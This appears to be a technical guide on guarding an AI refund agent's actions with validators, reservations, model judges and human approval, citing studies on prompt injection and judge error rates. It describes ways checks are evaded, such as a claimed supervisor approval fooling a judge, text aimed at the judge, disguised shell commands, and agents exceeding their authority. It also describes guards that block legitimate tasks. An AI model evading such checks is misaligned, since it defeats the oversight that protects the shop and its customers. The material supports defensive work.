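The kernel test used ActPlane, which checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message. The table lists the kernel as covering tool calls, but a real product covers only the operations it monitors. The harness checks had covered those seven tool calls, so the two together would leave only the network message unchecked. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining the two positions but didn't test the combination. ActPlane was also hard to deploy,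 since it failed to load on the other two kernel versions they tried.

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of the table, including every "depends", comes from analysis alone. "Checked" means only that a check evaluated the action, so a gateway that wrongly approved a $5,000 refund for an $80 kettle would still count as having checked it. The study used no attacks and didn't measure how good the policies were. Its strongest evidence is about the actions that ran without any check, because better rules would not have stopped them.

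### Moving the payment key behind the check

The refund agent uses two of the paths that a check on tool calls misses. One is the order update after each run, which results from the model's text, not a tool call. To cover it, the shop needs a check in the function that writes the update.

The other path is a scheduled job. Suppose the invented shop has an old script that runs every night, finds tickets closed with the label "compensate", and pays the amount written in each one. The script uses the same payment key as the refund tool. The agent can close tickets, so it can cause a refund by choosing that label, and the wrapper on the refund tool never runs. The script also makes closing a ticket irreversible, although the shop's inventory listed that action as reversible.

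This is how the five positions compare for the $80 refund:

| Position | Information available to the check | What it misses | Change for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper on the refund tool | Order number, amount, shop's database | Nightly script | A few lines around one function |
| Hook in the harness | The same, plus earlier calls in the run | Nightly script, order update | One function and its registration |
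| Gateway | None yet | Everything, until the tools move to a server | New tool server |
| Payment account | Amount and card, from any program with the key | Delivery date, identity check | One setting, no code |
| Operating system | A connection to the payment company | Order number, amount | Machine set-up |

The shop could wrap the nightly script too, but that wouldn't help with the next program someone gives the key to. It is safer to move the key behind the check, which takes four steps:

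1. Find every program that holds the payment key.
2. Set up a small refund service that takes an order number and an amount, applies the shop's rules, and then calls the payment company. Run it under its own account, so that no other program can read its key.
3. Change the refund tool and the nightly script so that they call this service.
4. Give the service a new key and cancel the old one.

Until the shop cancels the old key, a forgotten copy in a settings file would still work. Cancelling it may also reveal a program the shop overlooked, because that program's payments will start to fail. The service can start in log-only mode, recording its verdicts without blocking anything.

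The agent barely changes. The refund tool keeps its name and arguments, but the function behind it now calls the service instead of the payment company. The $200 limit on the payment account is still useful in case the service's code has a mistake. Wherever the check sits, the agent must not be able to edit or stop it.

The shop can protect the email tool the same way, with a service that holds the mail password and fills in the recipient's address itself. The order lookup is less urgent, but the shop should eventually replace its shop-wide database account too.

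## Checking side-effecting actions before they run

Every refund now has to go through the shop's refund service, but the service still needs a validator to decide which refunds to pay. The validator checks each proposed refund against the shop's records and allows it, refuses it, or holds it for review by a person or a second model.

### Why writes deserve the checks

A validator could check every call the agent makes, but mistakes in calls that change something matter most. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, measured this on τ-bench. They compared runs by three models with a successful run of the same task, and counted how many more or fewer writes and reads each run contained. A regression then estimated how much each extra difference reduced the odds of success:

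| Model | Airline, per write | Airline, per read | Retail, per write | Retail, per read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |

Part of this gap arises because τ-bench scores a run mainly by the final state of its database. A missing or extra write usually makes the run fail, while an extra lookup leaves the database unchanged. The count also ignores arguments, so refunding $120 instead of $80 would not change it.

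Writes made up only 14–18% of the steps, so the shop could check every write and still let more than four-fifths of the agent's steps run without checking. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) similarly runs its validator only on commands, so the amount of checking grows with the number of commands, not the length of the conversation.

SABER's safeguard asks the user to confirm each write and repeats the rules to the model beforehand. It raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate by a relative 28% on airline tasks and 11% on retail tasks. The safeguard contains no coded rules, so these gains don't show how well a validator works.

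### Building the validator

The shop first has to decide what "refund once" means. Suppose it chooses once per order, and accepts that a customer with a second broken item will have to contact the staff. The check then takes 15 lines:

```
1   function check_refund(order_arg, amount_arg, run_id):
2       order_id = clean_order_number(order_arg)
3       amount   = to_cents(amount_arg)
4       order    = database.order(order_id)
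5       customer = database.verified_customer(run_id)
6       failed   = []
7       if not (order.customer == customer):             add "identity" to failed
8       if not (0 <= days_since(order.arrival) <= 30):   add "date" to failed
9       if not (0 < amount <= order.paid):               add "amount" to failed
10      if not (order.refund_count == 0):                add "repeat" to failed
11      if failed is not empty:   verdict = refuse
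12      else if amount > 20000:   verdict = review
13      else:                     verdict = allow
14      log the arguments, the facts, the failed tests and the verdict
15      return verdict, failed
```

**Intercepting the call.** The model still requests a refund with an order number and an amount. The harness adds the run's ID on line 1, so the model can't supply a different conversation's ID.

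**Cleaning the arguments.** The model may write the amount as "80", "$80.00" or "80 dollars". Lines 2 and 3 convert each argument to a single form, and if an argument has no clear reading, the service refuses the call. Whole cents are safer than decimal fractions, which computers often store inexactly. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a validator whose rules are programs in Lean, a language for writing software and machine-checked proofs. In the paper's tests on τ²-bench, 72 of the 1,702 calls the validator stopped had broken no rule and were blocked only because of price precision.

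Line 9 also needs its lower bound because a refund of −$80 would pass a test that checked only the maximum. After the check, the service must pay the cleaned amount, because another program might read the original text differently.

Cleaning is much harder for tools that accept free text. A shell command can store "rm", the delete command, in a variable and then run the variable, so a search for "rm -rf" finds nothing. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) expands such tricks in nine ways before matching and applies the most severe verdict from any version. The system judged about 93% of disguised commands correctly, but Yang had already patched the rules using the same test scenarios. The refund tool largely avoids this problem because it accepts only two narrow arguments.

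Lines 4 and 5 fetch the order and the verified customer from the shop's database. Neither the customer's messages nor text from earlier tool results can change what these lines return. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) applies the same principle to cloud infrastructure. Its software treats each action as a proposal and checks it against the system's true state. This check added a median of 12.4 milliseconds in the paper's own prototype.

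**Logging the verdict.** Line 14 should store the facts as they stood at the time of the verdict, along with the version of the rules. Otherwise, nobody can later work out why the service allowed a refund on an order that has since changed. He and Yu add a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous entry to each new one, so that later edits to the log can be detected. For a shop, keeping the log where the agent can't write is probably enough.

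### One allowed and one refused call

Take the $80 kettle that arrived cracked 12 days ago. In another run, with a kettle that arrived 41 days ago, the customer asks for an extra $40 for her trouble, and the model proposes $120. The validator tests both calls like this:

| Test | $80 refund | $120 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Verified customer owns the order | Pass | Pass |
| Arrived within 30 days | 12 days, pass | 41 days, fail |
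| No more than the customer paid | $80 of $80, pass | $120 of $80, fail |
| No earlier refund | Pass | Pass |
| Verdict | Allow | Refuse |

The validator runs every test even after one fails. If it stopped when the amount test failed, the model would probably correct $120 to $80 and try again, then be refused a second time because of the date.

A $340 refund on an order that arrived last week would pass all four tests and go to review. Since the agent's payment account is limited to $200 per payment, the supervisor would pay the refund from another account.

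### Cumulative limits

The once-per-order rule prevents the agent from paying out a $340 order as two refunds of $170. It doesn't help if the customer has two orders of $170 each. The agent could refund both in one conversation, and neither call would exceed $200.

To close this gap, line 12 should add the new amount to everything the shop has refunded this customer in the last 30 days. The first $170 refund then goes through, but the second brings the total to $340 and goes to review.

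A customer with several accounts could still get around that limit, so the shop can also set a daily limit on the agent's total refunds, say $4,000 if a normal day comes to $1,500 (both figures invented). This also limits the loss if a trick that works on the model spreads among customers, even if each refund looks normal on its own. Once the agent reaches the daily limit, though, honest customers have to wait too.

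### The gap between check and payment

Suppose the customer opens two chat windows and asks for the $80 refund in both. Two runs of the agent call the service at almost the same moment. The validator correctly finds no earlier refund in either check, because neither run has paid yet, so both refunds go through and the shop pays $160.

The solution is to reserve the refund as part of the check:

```
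1  start a database transaction and lock the customer's record
2  verdict = check_refund(order_id, amount, run_id)
3  if verdict is allow: save a reservation marked "pending"
4  commit the transaction, which releases the lock
5  if verdict is not allow: return it to the agent
6  result = payment_company.refund(order_id, amount, key = "refund-" + order_id)
7  mark the reservation "paid", "failed" or "unknown"
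```

The second call waits at line 1 until the first has saved its reservation. The check counts pending reservations as refunds, so the second call then fails the "repeat" test. Locking only the order would be enough for that test but not for the 30-day total, because two calls for different orders could still run at the same time.

LeanGuard also records a reservation before a tool runs. From that moment, an action that may happen only once is no longer available, even if the tool hasn't yet reported success.

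The same gap is much longer when a refund waits for approval. Another employee may refund the order during the few hours before the supervisor decides, so the service should run the whole check again after the approval. In LeanGuard, an approval can be used only once, and only for the exact action, arguments and state of the records that the user saw. SABER is less strict and runs the agent's next action directly after the user's reply. If the model changed the amount at that point, the new amount could go through.

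### Idempotency keys

A payment can also happen twice if the payment company's reply gets lost. The service then can't determine whether the customer has her money, so line 7 marks the reservation "unknown".

An idempotency key is a label that the service attaches to a payment request so that it can safely resend the request. If the payment company has already processed a request with the same key, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. Otherwise, it makes the refund.

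The key has to identify the refund, not the tool call. If the harness generated a random key for each call, the model's second request after a timeout would carry a new key, and the company would pay again. A key built from the order number is the same for both requests. If the company reports a definite failure, the service can release the reservation and use a new key for the next attempt.

Payment companies may delete old idempotency keys, so the shop still needs its own reservations. A reservation whose outcome is unknown should also keep counting towards the limits. LeanGuard keeps counting these reservations and doesn't retry their actions automatically, which is the right choice for a tool that doesn't support idempotency keys. The drawback is that a customer whose refund failed has to wait until someone notices the failure.

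### When the check itself fails

The database may time out, or an order may have no arrival date because the courier never reported one. In many programming languages, a comparison with a missing number returns false. A rule like "refuse if more than 30 days have passed" would then let the refund through. The validator avoids this on line 8 by requiring the number of days to be between 0 and 30, so a missing number fails the test.

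An unverified stranger could still pass the identity test on line 7. A run without verification has no customer, a guest order may not have one either, and some languages treat two missing values as equal. The database functions on lines 4 and 5 should therefore stop with an error whenever a value is missing.

Any such error must also block the refund, which engineers call failing closed. LeanGuard distinguishes an error from a "false" result and allows a call only if every relevant rule ran without an error. AgentTrust instead sends the action to review when the checker breaks, and Yang wrote 13 tests to confirm that it never allows an action by accident.

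For the refund agent, human review works well when a case is missing an arrival date, because an employee can look it up. During a database outage, however, hundreds of cases could pile up for review, so it is better to refuse them, tell customers to try again later and alert whoever maintains the database.

### Holding a payment instead of refusing it

Some refunds, such as a customer's third in two months, look doubtful but break no rule. Refusing them would be unfair to an honest customer, but the shop can't easily recover the money once it has paid.

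The service can split such a refund into two steps. It first records the refund as scheduled, and it sends the money only that evening, after running the check again. Until then, an employee can cancel the refund by changing one record. The agent must tell the customer that the shop has scheduled the refund, not that it has paid. The delay is worthwhile only if someone, or another program, reviews the scheduled refunds.

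The same method works for emails, which can wait in an outbox for ten minutes. For a closed ticket, the shop can simply restore the earlier status. This undo should first check that nobody has changed the ticket since, or it will erase their work, as Waghmare and Sufi found with restored files.

### What a refusal should tell the model

For the $120 refund, the refusal message could read:

```
Refused. The order arrived 41 days ago, and the limit is 30 days.
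The customer paid $80, so $120 is also too much.
No other amount will pass. Explain the 30-day limit to the customer.
```

It contains the rule, the facts that broke it and what the agent should do next. Sankar and colleagues tested the value of such messages on τ²-bench with five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. In one set of runs, a refusal stated only that the call had not run. In the other, it also named the failed rules and gave a hint:

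| | Bare refusal | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Refusals followed by the same call, refused again | 30% | 22% |
| Refused actions the agent later carried out correctly | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |
| Tasks solved | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Feedback clearly reduced pointless repetition, but the difference in tasks solved could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The largest model solved fewer tasks with feedback, though probably not because of it. In 35 of the 43 tasks that this model solved only with bare refusals, the run with feedback had no refusals.

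The low recovery rates overstate the problem, because some of the calls could not be corrected. Of the 1,613 calls that broke a rule, 344 either repeated something the agent had already done or attempted something the policy ruled out entirely. In these cases, the refusal message should make clear that there is nothing to correct, as the last line of the example does.

The message also becomes part of the prompt, and the model may repeat it to the customer. If an order belongs to someone else, the message shouldn't name that person. It also shouldn't reveal the daily limit, because an attacker could then stay just below it. The message can mention the 30-day limit, which is already public.

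If only an argument is wrong, the service could suggest a better one. LeanGuard includes a program that searches for a small change to make a refused call acceptable. It found one for 88 of 252 calls with a wrong argument, usually within a few milliseconds. Sankar and colleagues ran this search after the tests, so no agent received the suggestions.

In 64 of the 88 cases, the change redirected the refund to the customer's original payment method. The shop's agent can't make this mistake, because its refund tool has no argument for the card and the service looks it up. The service shouldn't silently correct an amount, though. If it paid $80 when the model had requested $120, the model might tell the customer to expect $120.

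### Limiting retries

A model can keep retrying a refused call even when the refusal messages are good. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent revise a refused call twice. If the call still fails, the system blocks it permanently and alerts a person, giving them the full history.

One study tested three guardrails on 580 invented scenarios, such as customer service and calendar tasks. One guardrail looks for missing or invalid arguments, one for necessary calls the agent skipped, and one for redundant or irrelevant calls. With Claude Opus 4.5, the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes and wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 that had succeeded. Across six models, they raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Adding safety instructions to the prompt instead changed the score by −0.3 to +5.5 points, and did worse than the guardrails for every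 model.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, makes all three judgements, although Naik and colleagues call these guardrails rule-based. The same model generated the scenarios and graded the results, so the guardrails may have done well partly because they applied the same standard of correctness as the grader. The experiment is decent evidence for returning feedback and limiting retries, but it provides little evidence about coded rules.

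The shop could similarly lock the refund tool after three refusals in one run and pass the case to an employee. It should count all refused refunds, not just identical ones, because a model could try $120, then $110, then $100 until an amount passes.

### Hand-written code or a rule language

The refund validator is ordinary code, so it can express any rule the shop can compute. Researchers have also designed special languages for such rules. These can make rules easier to read and reuse, but they differ in what they can express.

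AgentSpec, from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, gives each rule an event that triggers it, a condition and a response. The 30-day rule might look like this:

```
rule @refund_window
trigger issue_refund
check !arrived_within_30_days
enforce stop
end
```

Someone in charge of refunds could read this without being a programmer, but a programmer still has to write the function `arrived_within_30_days`, which does the difficult part. Besides stopping the action, a rule can prompt the user, have a language model reconsider, or run a different action.

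*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lists the tool calls an agent may make and blocks all others. Its rules check a tool's name and arguments, so they can cap a refund at $200. A general rule can't check the delivery date, because the date isn't an argument.

Progent partly makes up for this by changing its rules during a run. After the order lookup, a language model could propose narrowing the permission to this one order and at most $80. A separate program, a solver, checks whether each change adds permissions. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, and the rest need approval. If an injected message persuades the model to propose a new permission, the approver can still reject it. However, the solver can't detect that a narrower rule still permits a refund after 41 days.

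LeanGuard has the most expressive rules, which can use facts from the database and refer to earlier events, such as whether the agent has verified the customer. It allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no rule produced an error. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program evaluates the rules exactly as their formal definition requires, but a rule may still not match what the shop intended.

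| | Hand-written code | AgentSpec | Progent | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum amount per call | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery date from the database | Yes | Needs a hand-written function | Only through changes during the run | Needs code to fetch it |
| Earlier events in the run | If the shop stores them | Needs a hand-written function | Only through changes during the run | Built in |
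| Call that no rule covers | Shop's choice | Runs | Blocked | Blocked |

A policy language that works for one problem may do little for another. Shi and colleagues designed Progent to stop prompt injection, and it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Sankar and colleagues then used it to enforce the business rules in τ²-bench, with a Qwen model writing the policies. Forbidden calls took effect in 36 of 1,390 runs, compared with 28 without any guard, a difference that could be due to chance. ToolSafe, by Mou, Xue and colleagues, uses a trained model to judge each call. It reduced the number to 22, which wasn't a significant change either.

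For one agent with five rules, ordinary code is the better choice because the shop's programmers can already read and test it. A rule language starts to make sense when many agents share the same rules, or when people who don't program have to approve them.

### How well enforcement works

LeanGuard provides the most detailed evidence on a validator's benefits and drawbacks. Its τ²-bench rules cover 43 tools in three domains (retail, airline and telecom). A language model drafted the rules, and people corrected them. Five Qwen models each attempted 278 tasks once without a guard and once with LeanGuard. The agents executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbid without a guard, spread over 28 of 1,390 runs, and none with LeanGuard.

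The zero follows from LeanGuard's design, which runs only the calls its rules allow. The 33 is a minimum, because Sankar and colleagues couldn't check afterwards whether customers had agreed to each action. That may partly explain why Yu and colleagues, who did count missing confirmations, found far more violations on the same benchmark.

The experiment gives better evidence of the validator's drawbacks. With feedback, the share of tasks solved fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. But in retail, the domain most like the refund agent's, it fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, while the other two domains improved slightly. In a repeat with one model and four runs per task, the retail share fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. One of the retail rules was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and caused 158 of the refusals, so it may have caused some of the drop. A shop can therefore expect a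 validator to block some correct refunds, particularly if the validator's rules go beyond the written policy.

Sankar and colleagues also used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the agent as its user, while in an indirect one, the attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads.

| DTap result | Without a guard | With LeanGuard and feedback |
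|---|---|---|
| Direct injections that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect injections that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The last row makes the first two much less impressive. The agents in this test had no write permissions, so the guard also blocked the bookings, trades and emails that ordinary tasks required. In the travel, finance and legal domains, the agents completed no ordinary tasks.

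A single wrong refusal could also cause later steps to fail. In the medical domain, the guard refused to register patients, and most later calls then failed because the patient didn't exist. This accounted for 992 of the 1,918 ordinary tasks that only the unguarded agents completed.

The telecom agents are the exception: they completed as many ordinary tasks as before (about 75%), while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. But ordinary telecom tasks rarely need a write, so even this result doesn't show that the guard distinguishes legitimate writes from harmful ones. The τ²-bench results are better evidence on that point, because those agents could still make changes that the rules allowed.

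A check on tool calls also can't stop harm in the agent's reply. In the 289 DTap attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no calls that changed anything. Instead, the agents did things like misstate a bill or ask customers for unnecessary card details.

### A wrong refund that passes every rule

Validators enforce only the rules someone wrote down. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle also bought a toaster for $80, in a separate order that arrived 15 days ago. She asks for a refund for the kettle, but the agent picks the toaster's order number. She owns that order, it arrived within 30 days, she paid $80, and the shop has not refunded it. The total is also well below $200, so the service refunds the toaster order.

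The customer gets the right amount, so the mistake may go unnoticed. But the shop's records now show a refund for the toaster. If the toaster breaks next week, the validator will reject a legitimate refund because each order can be refunded only once. The kettle's order is still eligible for another $80 refund.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people can easily get wrong. Having a model write the rules doesn't solve this. Wang and colleagues found that when OpenAI's o1 wrote AgentSpec rules for household robots, about 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards.

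A validator also does nothing when the agent fails to act. If the refund agent never requests a refund the customer is owed, the service has no call to check. In Naik and colleagues' tests, skipping a necessary call was the most common mistake for all six models and made up more than half of the failures for three of them.

The objection is a reason not to rely on a validator alone, but the validator is still just as useful for the rules it contains. The shop can also add rules as it finds mistakes. To catch the toaster mix-up, the service could show the customer a button in the chat that reads "Refund $80 for the toaster?" and pay only after she clicks it. The text must come from the order record and the click must go straight to the service, so that the model can't alter either. The button would probably also catch refunds for customers who wanted an exchange. It won't help against a customer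 who is trying to cheat, because she will confirm a refund she isn't entitled to.

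## Sending undecidable actions to a model judge or a person

The refund service can compare dates and amounts, but some decisions depend on what a text means. Suppose the agent emails the customer with the cracked kettle and promises that the shop will refund her $80 and pay for any damage to her kitchen. The shop never offers to pay for damage, and no list of forbidden phrases would catch every way of promising it. Code also can't reliably tell whether a complaint asks for a refund or an exchange. The shop can send such decisions to a second language model, which engineers call a judge, or to a person.

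### What the judge reads

A judge needs the rule, the proposed call and enough context to decide whether the call breaks the rule. The whole trace is risky to include because it contains text that an attacker may have written, along with the agent's justifications for its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes tool results because they can contain injected instructions. It also removes the agent's prose, which could mislead the judge, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action.

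Anthropic compared this design with two others. A judge that also received the prose and the tool results did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A judge that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the judge can't determine whether the agent got the job's number from a query or made it up.

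Code can fill some of these gaps by collecting facts itself. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company later gave the judge more information about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

The shop has a further problem, because its user is a customer who may want money she isn't owed. Her messages are good evidence of what she wants, but not of what the shop owes her. To check an email for excessive promises, the judge can do without them:

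```
Rule:    Offer only a refund, a repair or an exchange.
Record:  Refund of $80 paid for one kettle.
Email:   We have refunded your $80 and will pay for any kitchen damage.
```

The second line comes from the refund service, not the agent. But the judge has to read the email, so an agent that has followed an injected instruction could still include text aimed at the judge.

The judge returns a verdict and a short reason. The shop can allow "unsure" as a verdict and send those cases to an employee, but this won't catch the judge's confident mistakes.

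### Google's semantic governance policies

In November 2026, Google released a preview of a judge for agents on its Gemini platform, under the name semantic governance policies. A company writes its rules in plain English, and a language model applies them to each tool call. Google Cloud describes the process in its documentation:

1. The agent's model proposes a tool call.
2. A gateway between the model and the agent intercepts the response.
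3. The gateway sends the judge the call, the company's rules and the conversation. The judge also receives descriptions of the available tools.
4. The judge tests whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules.
5. If the call passes both tests, the response continues unchanged. Otherwise, a denial message replaces the call, and the agent can explain the reason to the user.

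Unlike a gateway in front of tool servers, this one receives every call the model proposes, including calls to functions in the shop's own code, so the shop wouldn't have to move its five tools to a server. But according to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the agent must run on Google's platform with certain settings, and a team must redeploy an agent that lacks them.

Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of a finance agent whose only rule is that unreleased results must stay inside the company. The judge allows an email to the company's controller. It denies an email to an outside investor because of the rule, even though the user requested it. In the third case, a planning document contains hidden instructions to delete some drafts. No rule covers deletions, but the user never asked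 for any, so the call fails the intent test.

The intent test suits an employee's assistant better than the refund agent. The test could stop a refund when the customer wanted an exchange, but it would allow a dishonest customer's request because she does want the refund. The shop would have to rely on the second test to stop her.

A judge can apply a rule as written and still allow an unapproved action, because it has no record of real approvals to check. In one of Google Cloud's examples, a rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval. The user writes that a vice president approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign because the conversation now mentions an approval. The customer who claims that a supervisor approved her $340 refund by phone could get past a judge in the same way.

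Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warned that the judge's verdicts may vary because they "come from an LLM, which is probabilistic". She recommends reviewing verdicts before enforcing them and keeping other controls in place. The judge also skips streamed responses, which the model sends piece by piece as it writes them. Faisal (2026), in *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action*, adds that it doesn't evaluate text-only replies. The judge would therefore miss the kitchen promise if the agent made it in the chat instead of an email.

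Google Cloud's sample configuration blocks the action if the judge is unavailable. A company can also replace the judge's reason for a denial with a fixed message, so that the reason doesn't reveal confidential details to the user.

### How often judges are wrong

Faisal reports that Google plans to test its judge on AgentDojo in a later post. For now, Anthropic provides more detailed figures for its judge, which works in two passes. The first pass answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, a second pass reasons through the same input before deciding.

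| Anthropic's test | Error | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes most false blocks but lets more dangerous calls through. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the judge's prompt but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

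A harder test produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an experiment with 128 scenarios based on four maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. The prompts varied in specificity, in how much the action could affect and in how risky the setting was. Across 253 actions, Claude Code allowed 81.0% of those that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Claude Opus decided which actions were acceptable, with some human verification.

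Some of those misses occurred because Claude Code runs certain calls, including file edits inside the project, without sending them to the judge. Of the 160 actions that reached the judge, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. These rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the judge.

To see what this range means for the shop, suppose the agent sends 1,000 emails and 20 of them promise too much (invented figures). Neither test involved emails, so the borrowed error rates are only an illustration:

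| Error rates borrowed from | Good emails blocked, of 980 | Bad emails sent, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's real traffic and real overreach | 4 | 3 |
| Stress test, calls that reached the judge | 313 | 14 |

The shop could accept the first row, but in the second the judge would do more harm than good. The shop therefore has to test the judge on its own emails.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the judge against deliberate attacks by inserting synthetic ones into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the judge missed 12% of them at first and 7% after it was strengthened. In a separate prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded with the judge on. Only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the judge, so it had very few attacks left to stop. The same test's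 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that judges help. Attacks on that model succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% in Codex's automatic review mode, although the two modes may differ in more than the reviewer.

### Letting the agent revise its action

If the judge blocks the whole email because of one sentence about the kitchen, the customer never learns that her refund has gone through. A better response is to have the agent remove that sentence and send the rest.

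In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Tri-Guard, a judge model with 9 billion parameters, for this purpose. It returns "proceed", "update" or "refuse", along with written feedback. "Update" means that the task is legitimate but the planned action isn't. The agent then revises its plan and Tri-Guard checks it again, up to three times. In the paper, 93.4% of "update" verdicts led to a final decision at the next check.

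Sun and colleagues tested it with four agent models on ordinary tasks that contained injected instructions, either in the user's request or in a tool result. They also ran the same loop with the base model from which they had trained Tri-Guard. Averaged over the agents and both kinds of injection, the results were:

| | No judge | Base model as judge | Tri-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 74% | 5% | 10% |
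| Original tasks completed | 28% | 26% | 69% |
| Runs in which the agent refused | 5% | 57% | 20% |

The base model stopped more attacks than Tri-Guard, but mostly by getting the agent to abandon the task. With Tri-Guard as the judge, about twice as many attacks succeeded, and the agent completed more than twice as many tasks. Both judges used the same loop, so the loop alone doesn't explain the difference. Training taught Tri-Guard when to choose "update".

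The benefit may be smaller with a strong agent model. When the agent was GPT-5.1 and the injection was in a tool result, Tri-Guard cut successful attacks from 27% to 11% but raised task completion only from 70% to 73%. Each check also adds a model call, and each revision adds another.

Tri-Guard reads the full history, including the tool results that Anthropic withholds from its judge. Reading them probably helps Tri-Guard identify which part of a plan came from an attacker, but it also exposes Tri-Guard to the attacker's text. We can't tell from the experiment how serious this risk is, because the attacks targeted the agent rather than Tri-Guard. The email judge avoids this tradeoff because it can point out the kitchen promise without reading any tool results.

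### Pausing a run for a person

A person may need minutes or days to decide, and the agent's loop can't simply wait with the conversation in memory. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how its toolkit handles this. For the $340 refund, the steps would be:

1. The model requests the refund. The harness records an interruption instead of running the tool.
2. The run stops and returns the pending call with its saved state, which the shop can store in a database.
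3. A supervisor approves or rejects the call through the shop's own software.
4. The harness loads the saved state and continues the same run.

If the shop started a new run instead, the model would have to propose the refund again, possibly with a different amount or order. The sample code in OpenAI's documentation prints the tool's name and then approves every pending call, so if a team copied it unchanged, the agent would pause but nobody would review the calls.

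The supervisor's approval must apply to one exact refund. The safest method is to save the refund before asking, and then pay only what the shop saved:

```
1  save the request: order_id, amount, run_id, expiry time
2  store the run's state and stop
3  wait for the supervisor to approve or reject this request
4  if approved and not expired: run check_refund on the saved values
5  if the verdict is not refuse: pay the saved amount, mark the request "used"
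6  resume the run with the result
```

The model isn't involved in lines 3 to 5, so it can't change the amount after the approval. On line 4, the check will return "review" again because $340 is still above $200. The approval overrides that verdict, but it would not override a refusal. Lines 4 and 5 need the same lock and reservation as any other refund, and the money comes from the supervisor's account. The saved request also gives the shop the record of approvals that it lacked.

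OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the exact action and only the context needed to evaluate it. Here, the supervisor should see the product, the $340 refund, the price paid, the delivery date and any earlier refunds, all from the shop's database. The supervisor should also see the customer's complaint in her own words. If she writes that the supervisor approved the refund by phone this morning, the supervisor will know whether that's true, but a model judge couldn't. It's better to leave out the agent's summary, because its arguments could mislead a person as easily as a model judge.

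If nobody answers in time, OpenAI advises failing closed. For the shop, this means the request expires, no money goes out, and the agent tells the customer the decision will take longer.

### When people approve without reading

Approval only works if the approver reads the request. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do object when a question seems worth considering. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

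To measure attention directly, Anthropic then had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the judge blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked only six commands that the judge would have allowed, so requiring both approvals would have blocked 943. Testers also became less careful over time, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

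A vendor ran this study, and the result favours its product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer or a supervisor responsible for the money. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, because those conditions didn't change between early and late prompts.

Anthropic responded by asking people for approval less often. In August 2026, it made the judge the default for new sessions on several of its plans. A session returns to manual approval after the judge blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

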